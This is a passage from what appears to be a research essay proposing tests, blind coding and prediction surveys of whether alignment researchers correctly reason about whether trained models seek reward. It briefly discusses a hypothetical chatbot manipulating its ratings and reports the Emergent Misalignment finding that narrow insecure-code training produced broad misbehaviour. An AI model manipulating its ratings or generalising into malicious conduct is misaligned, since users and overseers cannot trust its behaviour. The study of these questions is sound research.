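*Helping Students Recognize and Resolve Reasoning Inconsistencies* (Kellar, 2025) gives a real example of why such a comparison matters. Students answered questions about a pulse travelling along two springs joined end to end. Of the 623 who passed the screening question, 290 (47%) missed the target question. But 205 (33%) also missed related questions without the tempting feature. The 14-point difference is rough because those questions tested related but not identical knowledge, but it would still be unsafe to attribute the whole 47% to the tempting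 feature.

### What could make the test unfair

The answer key might assume one side's forecast. If the target question asked whether the chatbot will manipulate its ratings, Christiano and Turner could disagree even if both understood training. Asking what follows from the description avoids this problem, provided respondents notice the wording. People on both sides should approve the key before anyone takes the test, and the organisers should drop any question whose answer the two sides can't agree on.

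Respondents may also recognise a question. Most alignment researchers know about CoinRun, so a question about a coin would test their memory. Hestenes and colleagues warned that students can memorise the inventory's answers, and that the answers mean little without the reasoning behind them. The organisers would need to set the questions in new situations each round and should ask people whether they had seen a similar problem. The screening question could remind people of the principle, so some respondents should get the target question first.

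Expertise can change how people read a term. An expert might choose "training taught it to maximise ratings" as a description of the algorithm, without meaning that the chatbot wants ratings. Greenman and colleagues tagged answers that were correct on a reasonable reading they hadn't intended. For instance, they used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students took it to mean that the light is off now. The tag applied to 18 errors among the 57 students and, after some rewording, to one among the researchers. The rewording may explain the drop, but the researchers were also more experienced and answered fewer questions.

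Asking people to explain their answers would help identify such readings and would also reveal ideas that the options leave out. Rebello and Zollman (2004) turned four questions from the force inventory into open-ended ones and found that many students gave answers that weren't among the original options. When Rebello and Zollman added these answers as options, many students chose them.

### Arguments and predictions

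Researchers may reason more carefully on a test than in an essay, or less carefully because nothing depends on their answers. Two other measures are closer to their real work.

The first test is blind coding of published arguments. Researchers would collect a random sample of passages about what a trained model will pursue, including passages nobody has complained about. They would remove names, dates and venues, then give the passages to coders who disagree about how likely reward-seeking is. For each passage, the coders would mark whether the writer infers reward-seeking by definition, rules it out by definition or gives another reason, or whether the passage is too ambiguous to classify. The share of faulty passages would be the base rate that Turner's complaint lacks.

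The coders' agreement has to exceed what chance would produce. If two coders each mark 10% of passages as faulty at random, they will agree on 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most agreement above chance that was possible. Agreement on 90% of passages would give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.44. Greenman and colleagues reached 0.91 in a final test on 28 formulas, but they noted that high agreement shows only that coders have aligned their biases, not eliminated them, which is a good reason to choose coders from both sides.

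The second measure is to record people's predictions about an experiment before they know its results. *Emergent Misalignment* reported that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated settings. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that they had first asked a small group to predict the result, and that the group did not expect it. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, adds that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour.

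These predictions avoid hindsight, but they are weak evidence of whether respondents used the principle. The principle leaves open how a model trained on insecure code will behave elsewhere, so a respondent who used it could still have been surprised by malicious behavior. However, they should not have been certain that the model's behavior would otherwise stay the same. The survey would have shown more about respondents' reasoning if it had collected probabilities and reasons.

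In 2023, before publishing *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner and his colleagues asked readers to give probabilities for how an agent they had studied would behave. In training, the agent earned a reward for reaching cheese, which was always near the top-right corner. They asked what the agent would do with cheese elsewhere, and how often its preferred move would be the one with the highest future reward by its own estimate. Someone who assumed that the agent pursued reward should have expected these moves to match nearly always. But the readers were volunteers, not a representative sample, and they could see each other's public answers.

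A stronger design would ask respondents to predict the results of two unpublished experiments that use the same reward but different training situations. In one, the coin might always be on the right, and in the other it might sometimes be on the left. People who reason only from the reward will make the same prediction for both. The organisers could also leave the word "reward" out of the descriptions they give to half of the respondents and compare the two groups' predictions.

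### Results that would favour each explanation

Wrong answers alone can't distinguish the five explanations for why people fail to use the principle. The organisers could randomly assign people who missed the target to receive a reminder of the principle, an objection to the particular inference, or neither, and then let them try again.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| They learned the principle only as words. | They can define the terms but fail the screening and matched questions too, and a reminder does not help. |
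| They did not recall it. | They pass the screening question and miss the target, but a reminder alone corrects most of their errors. |
| An intuition outweighed it. | Most errors favour reward-seeking, an objection helps more than a reminder, and hurried people make more errors. |
| They were using shorthand. | Their explanations agree with the principle, and they answer correctly when the question avoids the disputed words. |
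| They disagree on substance. | They correctly say what follows but still forecast reward-seeking, and their forecast changes for a model to which their reason does not apply. |

Hestenes found something like the first pattern when he interviewed 16 graduate students in physics. Only two understood why things float, but a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle. Three students also misunderstood Newton's third law, and all three corrected their mistakes when he drew attention to them with questions. They may have failed to recall what they knew, but well-chosen questions can also teach people something new.

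Even correct answers don't show that the intuition has gone. *Using Eye-tracking to Study Intuitive Reasoning on a Kinematics Graph Tasks* (Speirs and Sandlin, 2025) recorded where 63 students looked on the graph of two cars. Every student who answered correctly looked first at the point where the lines cross, which is the tempting wrong answer. The crossing is eye-catching, so looking at it first doesn't prove they considered it as an answer. But among students who chose the crossing, those who had passed both screening questions looked at it for longer than those who had failed them, which suggests they felt some conflict. With written questions, the organisers could look for a similar conflict in response times.

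The comparison between reminders and objections would need many people. Splitting the 64 respondents who missed the target question into three groups would leave about 21 in each, and two groups' success rates would then have to differ by about 30 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. Alignment is a small field, so the organisers would probably have to give each person several target questions or combine results from several rounds.
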